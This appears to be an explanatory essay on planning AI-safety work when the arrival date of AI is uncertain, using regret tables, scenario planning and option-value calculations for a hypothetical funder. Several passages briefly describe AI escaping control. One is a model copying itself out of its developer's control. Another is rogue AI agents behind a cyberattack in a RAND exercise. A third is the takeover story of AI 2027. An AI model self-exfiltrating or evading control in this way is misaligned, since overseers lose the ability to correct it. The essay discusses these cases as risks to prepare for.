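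Planners may also be tempted to include only the dates that suit them. Ord thinks a minister who hears that nobody knows when AI will arrive should prepare for every date that experts find credible. He told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the minister may instead feel free to assume any one of those dates.

### When a rejected plan changes the choice

The main technical objection to minimax regret is that adding a plan nobody chooses can change which of the other plans ranks best. Suppose we add a Long Shot plan that puts everything into a single twenty-year venture. Its payoff is −2 if AI arrives in 2028, 0 in 2035 and 20 in 2045. The 2028 payoff is negative because the plan draws people away from urgent work. The best payoff for 2045 rises from 12 to 20, which adds 8 to the regret of every other plan at that date.

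| Plan | Regret in 2028 | Regret in 2035 | Regret in 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Late | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed | 4 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Long Shot | 12 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

The funder now rejects Long Shot but switches from Mixed to Late, even though neither of those two plans has changed. The switch also depends on a guess about the distant future. If Long Shot were worth 17 in 2045, the funder would keep Mixed, but at 19 they would choose Late.

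This is a serious problem for AI safety, where it is easy to think of speculative plans with enormous payoffs at one date. Someone who favoured Late could get it chosen just by adding Long Shot to the list. Comparing expected payoffs avoids this problem, because adding a plan doesn't change the expected payoffs of the others. Long Shot would be worth 7.6, 0.8 and 5.4 under the funder's three forecasts, and would not rank first under any of them.

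Planners can also avoid the problem by satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting something good enough. They set an acceptable payoff in advance, then choose the plan that reaches it in the most futures. If the funder will accept a payoff of 6, Mixed passes at all three dates, Late at two, and Early and Long Shot at one each. Adding Long Shot makes no difference, because the funder compares each plan with a fixed standard instead of with the other plans. The water agency did the same when it set its 20% limit on extra cost.

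The plan that satisficing favors depends heavily on the standard. With a standard of 8, Late passes at two dates and Mixed at only one. Counting passes also doesn't show how badly a plan fails. With a standard of 7, Late and Mixed both pass at two dates, but Late achieves nothing at the third while Mixed achieves 6. A funder using this rule should therefore also check each plan's worst result.

### Ord's objection to minimising regret

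Ord's more basic complaint is that people choose plans that minimise regret instead of maximising impact. The summary of his July interview lists this as the thirteenth of 14 mistakes that people make about AI timelines. Ord imagines spending three and a half years writing a book, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher is preparing to print it. He would feel terrible, and he thinks people avoid long projects because they fear feeling like a "chump".

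Ord thinks this fear leads people to turn down projects that are worth the risk. He estimates that the risk of finishing too late reduces the expected value of a five-year project by only about a fifth. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one is therefore still worth eight times as much. He and Wiblin agree that even a 50% loss is small compared with the differences between projects.

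Ord is describing a feeling, though, and minimax regret would lead to the choice he recommends. Suppose the quick project does 1 unit of good whenever AI arrives, while the long one does 10 if it finishes in time and nothing if it doesn't. Choosing the long project brings a regret of 1 if AI comes early, and choosing the quick one brings a regret of 9 if AI comes late, so the rule favours the long project. People go wrong because they picture the wasted manuscript more vividly than the book they never wrote, whereas the rule includes both losses.

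Ord's argument against minimax regret is stronger in the funder's case. A funder who trusts the first forecast expects more from Late than from Mixed, but would choose Mixed under minimax regret. A funder who believes their probabilities and wants to do as much good as possible has no good reason to accept the lower expected payoff.

### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on a date

The best reply to Ord is that maximising expected impact requires probabilities, and decision-makers often disagree about them. Lempert and colleagues argue that testing plans across many futures can help people with different expectations agree on what to do.

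Suppose the funder's board has two members, one who believes the first forecast and wants Late, and one who believes the second and wants Early. By their own estimates, choosing Late would lower the second member's expected payoff by 3.8, and choosing Early would lower the first member's by 3.6. Choosing Mixed would lower them by just 0.8 and 0.9. Each member can use Ord's advice to decide which plan to prefer, but it doesn't cover how to settle their disagreement.

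The members could instead take a weighted average of their forecasts and maximise the expected payoff. They would only need to agree roughly on the weights, because Mixed has the highest expected payoff as long as the first forecast gets between 24% and 78% of the weight. They can therefore agree on Mixed if they accept that neither forecast should get more than three-quarters of the weight.

Members lose much more by compromising when their opinions are further apart. If the first member put the chance of arrival in 2028 at 2%, with the rest split equally, that member would lose 2.3 if the board chose Mixed. If the second member put it at 95%, with the other 5% on 2035, that member would lose about 3.7. The board would then do better to work out why its members disagree, or to divide the money between them.

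Planners can combine Ord's advice with robust decision-making. Before discussing probabilities, they can test their plans to find the conditions in which each does badly. They can then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to justify choosing a different plan. If everyone's estimate is on the same side of that figure, they don't need to agree on the estimate itself. Otherwise, they at least know which probability is worth arguing about. According to the summary of his interview, Ord also wants the safety community's work as a whole to hold up whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

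### How the method has reached AI

Researchers have applied the ideas behind robust decision-making to AI more often than its computational methods. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that predictions made under deep uncertainty can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. The newspaper coverage of *AI 2027* fits the warning about trust. The paper recommends that experts use several models, keep learning and develop robust plans together with the people who will use them.

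*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this thinking to the rules that leading AI companies publish for testing and restricting their most powerful models. Mengesha argues that these policies focus on preventing harm and largely neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Each company sets out when it will tighten its own safeguards, but the others may not know how it would reason or act in a crisis. For example, an AI model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was.

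Mengesha proposes a public register of responses to such scenarios. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would commit. The authority running the register would look for gaps and overlaps in these plans. Companies might also put up money they would lose if they did not act as promised.

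The proposed register would let people who disagree about AI timelines compare their planned responses without agreeing on how likely each scenario was. But companies have reasons to resist it. Mengesha points out that they profit from moving fast, and that keeping their intentions vague helps them negotiate with regulators and competitors. The register is also for coordinating responses to harm, so it would not show a funder how to divide money between early and late arrival dates.

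Other work argues for robust plans qualitatively. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including very capable AGI before 2030. It therefore calls for "anytime" safety measures that developers can apply whenever needed, alongside more fundamental research that could take many years. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make avoiding strategic disaster its first priority, whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

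Sarma and colleagues likewise tell planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than optimise for a single date. They suggest that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is plausible for something like secure computer systems, but it isn't true of every plan. The funder's Early plan prepares for the most demanding date and has the lowest payoff of the original three plans if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045.

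Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested responses to an AI crisis with people instead of simulations. In *Infinite Potential*, they ran one two-hour exercise four times, with different groups playing senior American officials facing a massive cyberattack. Such exercises can show what decision-makers would want to know or have ready, but four runs of one scenario cannot show where a plan would fail across thousands of futures.

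Nobody appears to have run the full computation on AI arrival dates. RAND says it uses robust decision-making for water, energy and coastal resilience. As of June 2026, Drescher had seen no computer modelling of this kind for AI governance and knew of nobody working on it. The software already exists, and Drescher suggests that a small team could build a shared model for think tanks to adapt.

Building a credible model would be harder than running it. Hydrologists can estimate how much less water will reach an aquifer if rainfall drops by 10%, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much a hundred extra safety researchers would reduce the risk from AI. The analysts could try many estimates, as they did with compensation after a terrorist attack, but the results would still depend on which possibilities they thought to include. Drescher also warns that if several think tanks based their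 strategies on the same model, anything it left out could cause all those strategies to fail together.

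## Scenario planning: preparing for several dates in detail

In scenario planning, planners describe a few possible futures in words and work out what they would do in each. They can do this even when they cannot build a credible computer model. Robust decision-making tests a plan against hundreds of futures, each little more than a row of numbers, while scenario planning uses a handful and fills in details such as who leads in AI, which laws exist and what has already gone wrong.

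A scenario is a consistent story about how events could unfold, and its writers need not think it likely. A forecast gives the funder a probability that AI will have arrived by 2035, whereas in a scenario the funder assumes it arrives that year and considers what the world would look like and whether the plan would still make sense.

### Preparing for an oil shock without a date

The oil company Shell developed the best-known version of the method. In 1965 it introduced a computer system that planned its business six years ahead. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) recounts that executives shut the system down in the early 1970s because it got a lot wrong and many of their commitments ran longer than six years.

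*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes Shell's early attempts at scenario planning. Planners at Shell's French company, where Pierre Wack was an economist, began by combining two obvious uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting futures led only to simplistic and conflicting strategies. A later set of scenarios for Shell's top managers had the same problem. The managers were used to gambling millions on oil wells, but they could judge those risks from the geology, and the scenarios gave them no comparable basis for judgment.

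The planners then tried to separate what events had already settled from what was still open. Wack's example of a settled outcome is high water reaching towns down the Ganges, which anyone can predict days ahead once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper river. The planners studied each oil-producing country and found that none had both ample reserves and a use for all the money that pumping them would bring in. Producers would therefore limit output while demand kept growing, and prices would jump.

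To convince managers who expected business as usual, the team also wrote out what business as usual would require. One version, the "three miracles" scenario, needed huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply.

By 1973 Shell's planners were sure a shock was coming but did not know when. An AI safety planner may be similarly confident that transformative AI is coming but unsure of the year. Shell's team wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five or fifteen years late. They believed neither, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. A new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. The team also simulated the shock before, during and after a recession, and as a result prepared for a much worse downturn.

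Shell's 1972 scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in October 1973. By Wack's account, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres had acted on those scenarios. The 1973 set worked better, partly because the oil embargo soon persuaded the doubters. Most other companies that write scenarios also struggle to base decisions on them, according to strategy+business.

This story is Wack's account of his own team's work, though people often tell it as a triumph of foresight. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran. They found no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors. They conclude that scenarios about a particular project or country improved decisions, while the global ones helped only indirectly.

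### Choosing the futures

The usual method today has four steps:

1. Choose the uncertainties that matter most to the decision and that nobody can settle yet.
2. Combine them into a few futures that differ clearly and make sense as stories.
3. Work out how each plan would fare in each future, and amend the plans.
4. List the early signs that would suggest each future was on its way.

Scenarios can include uncertainties besides the date of AI's arrival. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* uses two: whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. It contains five scenarios, each with two endings.

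In March 2025 the Canadian government and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, held a workshop for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes the five scenarios for 2030 that the group discussed. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses, how well people can control it, and how many leading developers there are. Two of them have controllable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. The main danger is a war fought with AI if two or more actors have it and global tyranny if only one does, a difference that a government planning only around the date would miss.

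The number of scenarios also matters. Shell's early sets had six or seven. By the mid-1970s three were common, but managers tended to take the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the planners usually wrote two. Shell avoided pairing a good future with a bad one, because managers learn little from a world where everything goes well and do not want to think about one where everything goes badly.

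### Whether to attach probabilities

Wack and his colleague Ted Newland asked only that a scenario be plausible. They rejected both an American style of scenario planning that gave each future a probability and a French style that concentrated on what *should* happen. Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly ask readers to set aside for a while the question of which future is most likely and consider what they would do in each. If a group starts by debating the odds, it may never discuss a future that most members think unlikely, even if it would do the most damage.

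But planners eventually have to choose, and the funder cannot decide between the Early and Late plans without some view of the odds or a rule such as minimax regret. Readers may also assign their own probabilities without noticing. Someone who sees four scenarios might give each a 25% chance. If the writers then split the fastest one into two versions, fast progress would seem to have a 40% chance, though nobody had learned anything new.

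appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* does give probabilities: 5% that AI levels off, 50% that it continues at its present pace and 45% that it accelerates. It also lists 19 measures worth taking in all three cases and 12 that prepare for the two faster ones. If the percentages changed, a government would have to reconsider only the 12. This seems a better approach than refusing to discuss probabilities at all, as long as the planners sort the measures first.

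### Fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a research note that its authors call rough, describes three worlds that differ in when AI can do all the work of AI research. The note mainly compares how much good people can do in each world, but the descriptions are useful in themselves.

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
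|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, perhaps through a newer company or a government project, but possibly China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Institutions | Much like today's, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI and no major US government funding for safety research | Governments and companies have had years to get used to AI at least as good as today's | AI is deeply embedded in the economy, and the safety community has had twenty more years to learn and raise money |
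| Progress afterwards | Very fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Work that does especially well | Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques; investing in today's leading AI companies | Outreach to students; support for politicians in junior offices; building up AI safety research in China | The same long-term work, with Chinese safety research more likely to matter |

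The work in the last row depends on more than the time available. A candidate for state office needs years to rise to a position with real influence over AI. An investment in today's leading companies does best if AI arrives before the market crashes or a competitor overtakes them. In the 2027 world, the safety community would be rich from its stakes in AI companies but could not spend most of the money well in time. In the 2045 world, it would have enough time but might find the field crowded or the important work happening in China.

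The funder's ten-year training programme does better the later AI arrives, if only dates are considered. But the scenario descriptions also show that graduates trained to work only with American companies and officials might be in the wrong country. The funder could partly fix this now by paying for exchanges with Chinese universities, which would help in both of the later worlds.

The funder can also use the descriptions to list early signs of each scenario. A large speed-up in AI research inside the leading companies, like the one METR estimated in November 2026, is evidence for the 2027 scenario. A crash in those companies' value would be evidence against it. China learning to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers would be little evidence about the date, but it would make Chinese leadership more likely if AI came late.

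Forethought adds that preparing for an early date can also help if the date turns out to be later, since researchers who work on urgent problems now could move on to others. The reverse is harder, because some work for later dates loses value if nobody starts it soon.

### Government scenarios for 2030

Several governments have written scenarios with a fixed year and a varying level of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, used interviews with experts, a review of research and past trends to describe what AI might be able to do by 2030:

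- Progress stalls: AI is about as capable as in late 2025. It quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- Progress slows: AI does clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- Progress continues: AI does many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people at thinking tasks and sets its own course towards broad goals.

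Hobbs and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the four scenarios, because the evidence did not rule any of them out and the experts had little confidence in their own predictions. They used information up to October 2025. In November 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which is more than three working days. The first scenario is therefore no longer possible as written, and AI has already reached roughly the task length that the second scenario described for 2030.

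In July 2026, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) set out five scenarios in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. AI becomes more capable in all five. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the aim is to help officials make policies more robust. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* had already set out five scenarios for the same year, so officials who had built a policy around those would have needed to test it again well before 2030.

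*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on the OECD's work to propose rules for public bodies that would work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. Each body would review its rules on a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but frequent reviews make sense when a scenario can become obsolete within a year.

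### Rehearsing the day after

Officials can also act out a scenario. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen people spend two hours responding to an imagined AI crisis, usually playing the roles of senior American officials. According to Girven, who describes the project for RAND, the team ran 52 sessions with nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time.

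In one scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks Washington for help. Over six sessions, players repeatedly wanted a trustworthy way to check such technical claims, an established way to work with the leading AI companies, fast threat analysis and the ability to act quickly.

Robot Insurgency is the cyberattack scenario from the exercise by Smith and colleagues. Players do not know at first who is behind the attack, and about a week later in the story they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so identifying the attacker quickly became a priority. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications and a plan for finding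 and shutting down compromised machines. They thought the United States had not done the preparation such a plan would need.

A revision to AGI timelines would change the urgency of these requests but not their content. The exercises cannot show whether filling these gaps would work, because the designers chose each crisis and the players never faced the consequences of their decisions.

### One story in full detail

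*AI 2027* presents one detailed story instead of a set. Lifland told AXRP that many people had said some kind of AI takeover could happen, but that hardly anyone had worked through how. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, although many of the details were individually unlikely. For example, Lifland recalled giving the AI's goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

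Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have produced a realistic story either. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any month, it most likely won't happen, but the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A story with no drastic events would probably be calmer than the actual future.

While working through the details, the authors also discovered that they could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic for an ending in which governments slowed AI down for long enough to make it reliably safe. In the hopeful ending they published, the slowdown lasts only a few months and humanity is lucky that the safety work succeeds.

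However, *AI 2027* is seriously limited as a tool for dealing with uncertain dates, because AI takes off in the same year in both of its endings, which differ in how people respond to the danger. Once Kokotajlo's median had moved, the team could adjust the figures for computing power fairly easily, but moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

The team hoped other people would write their own scenarios in response. Some did, but few were as exciting as Lifland had hoped. If equally vivid stories about 2032 and 2045 had appeared, readers could have compared several scenarios. Instead, millions of people read one story with a year in its title, and newspapers later treated that year as a failed prediction.

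In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published another long scenario, *AI 2040*. Subtitled "Plan A", it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the delay depends on a deal that each side can check the other is keeping. Even with the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

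Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list. The year in the plan's title is a goal for governments, but someone who sees only the old and new titles could easily think the forecasters have pushed their date back by thirteen years. A planner who treated the new year as a forecast would be assuming that the plan had already succeeded.

### What happens to people's judgement

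Experiments give some support to using several scenarios instead of one. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied three workshops where American transport experts assessed real proposals for roads, railways and ports over thirty years. The experts gave their opinions before the workshop, after spending the morning on one scenario, and again after hearing about all of them.

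After one scenario, the experts became more favourable to investments that were useful in it and less favourable to those that were not. The researchers had assigned scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the experts could not choose futures that suited their existing views. Similarly, someone who reads only a scenario about 2027 will probably lean towards plans that suit 2027.

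In the second workshop, after hearing about all the scenarios, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence stayed at about 81%. They also came to prefer more flexible ways of making some investments, which would help a planner who expects further revisions. No comparison group discussed the investments without scenarios, so the discussion itself may have caused some of these changes. The workshops also could not show whether the new judgements were better, because the results will take decades to appear.

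Phadnis and colleagues found only three previous experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. Scenarios made participants less sure of their estimates in one experiment and more sure in another. In the third, scenarios made their answers depend less on how a question was worded. A separate study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but this may be because successful companies have more time and money for it.

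More worryingly, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that working through scenarios led expert forecasters to give higher probabilities to events that did not happen (summarized in Econlib, 2006). The effect was strongest among "foxes", his name for people who draw on many ideas, when they were specialists in the subject. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, avoided the error by dismissing the unfamiliar possibilities. Foxes usually forecast better, but their open-mindedness did not protect them from this error.

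This kind of error could change the funder's plan. Suppose the right probabilities for 2028, 2035 and 2045 are 20%, 40% and 40%, which make Late the best plan. After reading a vivid story about 2028, the funder raises its probability to 35% and splits the rest equally between the other two dates. Mixed now appears to have a higher expected payoff than Late, 6.98 compared with 6.5, though the funder has learned nothing about AI. Under the right probabilities, switching from Late to Mixed lowers the expected payoff from 8.0 to 7.2.

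Equally vivid stories about the other two dates would help. If the stories raised the three probabilities from 20%, 40% and 40% to 30%, 60% and 60%, the total would be 150%, and scaling it back to 100% would restore the original figures. Real stories will not all be equally persuasive, but making the probabilities add up to 100% still removes the part of the error that all three estimates share.

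### When the forecast moves

The 2026 forecast revisions were a good test of whether a set of scenarios holds up when opinion changes. Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI began the year close to the middle one of Forethought's three worlds, although the milestones are not identical. By November, an arrival before 2028 had become a serious possibility. A planner who had worked through all three worlds in January could have given more weight to their existing notes on the earliest, while one who had prepared only for 2035 would have had to start again.

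A set of scenarios prepares planners only for dates within its range. In 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2060. A planner who spaced three scenarios around it, at 2045, 2060 and 2075, would have had no scenario that fit when forecasts moved to the late 2020s. Shell's planners now replace or update their scenarios as needed, partly because people become attached to familiar ones.

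Planning for the middle scenario, a habit Shell noticed among managers, is just as dangerous. If the funder reads all three of Forethought's scenarios and then plans for 2035 because it is in the middle, they have gone back to a point estimate. They would choose the Late plan, which achieves nothing if AI arrives in 2028. To avoid this, the funder has to use each scenario to change the plan, for example by adding the one-year fellowships.

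A funder that has already thought about advanced AI arriving early can avoid months of confusion when the forecast changes, but it will still face switching costs.

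## Option value: what it is worth to be able to change course

The funder can keep switching costs down by starting with a plan that is easy to change. But a flexible plan may achieve less than one designed for the timeline that turns out to be right, so the funder needs to know what flexibility is worth. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, first for decisions about forests and later for decisions about factories. They usually advise someone facing an irreversible choice to wait for more information, but this is often bad advice in AI safety.

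### The value of deciding later

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied decisions about whether to develop natural land. Claude Henry did so separately in the same year. An owner who clears a forest cannot put it back, but one who preserves it can still clear it later, after learning more about what it is worth. Quasi-option value is the benefit of being able to use that later knowledge. The "quasi" distinguishes it from the older idea of option value, which, unlike quasi-option value, depends on people disliking risk.

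Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a model with two periods. Let B₂(0) be the benefit in the second period if the land is still wild, and B₂(1) the benefit if it is farmland. The owner doesn't know these amounts at first but learns them when the second period begins. Then

quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

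The first term is what an owner expects to get by learning the amounts and then choosing the larger. The second is what the owner expects to get by choosing based only on the averages. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn.

Suppose farming brings in 20 in the first period and 100 in the second. Leaving the forest wild brings in nothing in the first period and either 160 or 20 in the second, with equal odds.

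- Clear the forest now: 20 + 100 = 120.
- Preserve it now and decide later without learning anything: 100, because the forest's average value of 90 is less than the 100 from farming.
- Preserve it now and decide later with full knowledge: 0.5 × 160 + 0.5 × 100 = 130.

The quasi-option value is 130 − 100 = 30. An owner who overlooks the chance to learn would clear the forest, since 120 is more than 100, but an owner who expects to learn should preserve it for now.

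Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that could build a factory has something like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Economists call this a real option. Building the factory uses up the option, so the company should count the option's value as part of the factory's cost.

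The two concepts give different numbers in the forest example, although Fisher argues that they are formally equivalent. The right to postpone is worth only 130 − 120 = 10, because an owner without it could clear the forest at once and receive 120. The numbers match only if preserving the forest would be the better choice even without learning. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a 2014 proof by Traeger that the two concepts are related but distinct. Planners usually need the smaller number, because it measures what they gain over having to commit today.

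Greater uncertainty can make flexibility more valuable. If the wild forest might be worth 180 or 0 instead of 160 or 20, its average is still 90, but the quasi-option value rises from 30 to 40. It rises because the owner benefits from the higher possible value and can avoid the lower one by farming. If the forest might be worth 95 or 85, the quasi-option value is zero, because information is valuable only if it could change the decision, and the owner would farm the land either way.

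A funder who expects new evidence to change AI timelines substantially should usually pay more for flexibility. Expecting revisions that come from a new definition of AGI or an overreaction to news doesn't justify paying more, because a funder who changes plans in response to them pays the cost of switching and gains nothing.

The few attempts to measure these values in environmental policy reached very different results. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, Bulte and colleagues found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. At Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about paying for cleaner water. People implicitly wanted compensation for giving up a year of learning before they decided, equal to more than 75%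 of the average amount they would pay.

### Near and Far

Suppose the funder thinks transformative AI is equally likely to be Near or Far, and will find out which in a year. Early work, such as building tests for the next AI models, is useful only if transformative AI is Near, and late-date work, such as training researchers, only if it is Far. The table shows what each kind of work is worth.

| Work | Begun now | Begun in a year |
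|---|---|---|
| Early work, in Near | 10 | 4 |
| Late-date work, in Far | 10 | 9 |

Early work loses more from a late start because there is less time left in Near. Switching from one kind of work to the other costs 2. The funder has these choices:

- Commit to either kind of work: 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- Wait a year, then start the right one: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5.
- Start late-date work, and switch in Near: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 6.
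- Start early work, and switch in Far: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (9 − 2) = 8.5.

Waiting is better than committing, as the economists' advice suggests, but starting early work and being ready to switch is better than both. Compared with starting early, waiting avoids the switching cost in Far but yields 6 less in Near. Since Near and Far are equally likely, waiting is the best choice only if a switch costs more than 6.

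Real evidence is rarely this conclusive. If the evidence points to the right answer only 80% of the time, starting with early work is worth 6.6 and waiting is worth 5.2. If it points to the right answer less than about 63% of the time, a funder who has started early work should not switch, whatever the evidence shows, so the option to switch is worth nothing.

### Whether it is easier to move from short to long

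People in AI safety often recommend preparing for short timelines first, because switching from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline one is easier than the reverse. If AI turns out to be far away, there will be time to make a new plan. The example supports this advice so far, since starting early work gives 8.5 and starting late-date work gives 6.

The result depends on late-date work keeping nearly all its value after a year's delay. Suppose late-date work started a year from now is worth 3 instead of 9.

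| Choice | Late-date work begun in a year is worth 9 | Late-date work begun in a year is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to either | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Start late-date work, switch in Near | 6 | 6 |
| Start early work, switch in Far | 8.5 | 5.5 |

Late-date work is now the better start. If Near and Far are equally likely and switching costs the same in either direction, the funder should start with whichever work would lose more from a delay, as long as switching would still be worthwhile. Early work is the better start only when Near is likely enough, which means a chance above about 27% in the original example and above about 53% in the second version.

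A one-year delay would rarely destroy 70% of the value of a training programme, though it might for work that depends on a brief opportunity, such as an election or a donor who will not wait. So if the delay is only a year, it is usually right to start with short-timeline work.

They are less convincing if the same choice comes up every year. AI could look as if it might be near every year for a decade, and a funder who began with urgent work each time would keep putting off the rest. If late-date work loses 10% of its remaining value with each year of delay, its value falls from 10 to 5.9 after five years and to 3.5 after ten. Work that grows by recruiting people can lose even more. If a research community doubles every two years, starting it five years late leaves it at less than a fifth of the size it could have been at any later date.

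Early work may also leave something useful in Far, such as experienced staff or tests that researchers can adapt. In the second version of the example, starting with early work is again the better choice if what it leaves is worth more than 1. But an organisation that has spent a year telling people that AI is near may lose more than 2 in credibility when it changes direction.

### When waiting for evidence fails

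Fisher points out that the right to postpone a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something while waiting. The OECD likewise says there is nothing to gain from delay if it won't reduce the uncertainty. The forest example also assumes that the forest will still be there when the owner decides.

Climate policy shows what happens without that assumption. Governments that cut emissions cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But the planet keeps warming while they wait, and they cannot reverse that either. The OECD explains that a sensible comparison has to include both losses. AI safety has the same problem, and the clearest evidence that AI is near may come only when it arrives.

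Suppose that in Near, AI arrives within the year, before the funder gets any useful evidence. A funder who waits then gets nothing in Near and 9 in Far, for an average of 4.5, which is worse than the 5 from committing blindly to either kind of work. The value of starting late-date work falls to 5, because the funder finds out too late to switch. Starting early work is still worth 8.5, because if the year passes without AI, the funder learns that it is far away and switches.

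Early work even comes out ahead in the second version, by 5.5 to 5. This is a better argument for beginning with short-timeline plans than the usual one, that there will be time to make a new plan. A funder can move to longer-term work after a quiet year, but nobody can start the early work once AI has arrived.

The calculation assumes that early work pays off in full before AI arrives, but some safety projects take more than a year, however urgent they are. If the early work is only half finished by then and worth 5, starting with it is still better in the original example (6 to 5) but worse in the second version (3 to 5).

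In practice, planners probably get something between full warning and none. METR's November estimate of faster progress was a warning of sorts, and anyone can follow the public trend in time horizons. A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. Six months might be enough to hire contractors to test a model, but probably not to pass a law and staff a regulator.

### Paying to keep a choice open

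A planner who cannot afford either to wait or to commit can run a small trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company deciding when to adopt AI while the technology keeps improving. The company can deploy AI now at a cost it cannot recover, run a cheaper pilot, or wait. If it deploys now, the capability of its system in the next period will be

m₀ + ρ(M − m₀)

where m₀ is the best capability available today, M is the best available in the next period, and ρ is the share of the improvement that the installed system can absorb. If today's best is 10, next period's is 20 and ρ is 0.3, the company will be working with 13. A company that waits can adopt the full 20, but its staff will have learned nothing about using AI in their own business. After a pilot, the staff have some experience and the company can still deploy or give up.

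Safety programmes also differ in how easily they can be changed. A funder loses little by starting a course early if teachers can rewrite it every year as AI changes, but a course built around the flaws of one current model could soon be useless.

Suppose that, in the second version of the Near and Far example, the funder starts early work but also spends 0.5 on designing a training programme and reaching agreements with universities. If this preparation raises the value of starting the programme in a year from 3 to 7, the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (7 − 2) − 0.5 = 7. Starting with late-date work is worth only 6, so the preparation would be worthwhile if it cost less than 1.5.

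Governments may also need to prepare options in advance. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes a plan for "pacing" the automation of AI research if it becomes too dangerous. Officials would define the level of automation that posed severe risks. If AI companies exceeded it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. According to the proposal, this will be impossible without preparation now. A government that waits for clear evidence before preparing may have only cruder measures left, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

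### RAND's strategy for riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is the most direct attempt to apply this thinking to national security. They worry that countries will race for AGI in the belief that the first to build it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that expects to lose the race might attack before it falls too far behind. Frelinger and Mueller look to the Cold War for ways to reduce that danger. For instance, nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack gave both sides less reason to launch one.

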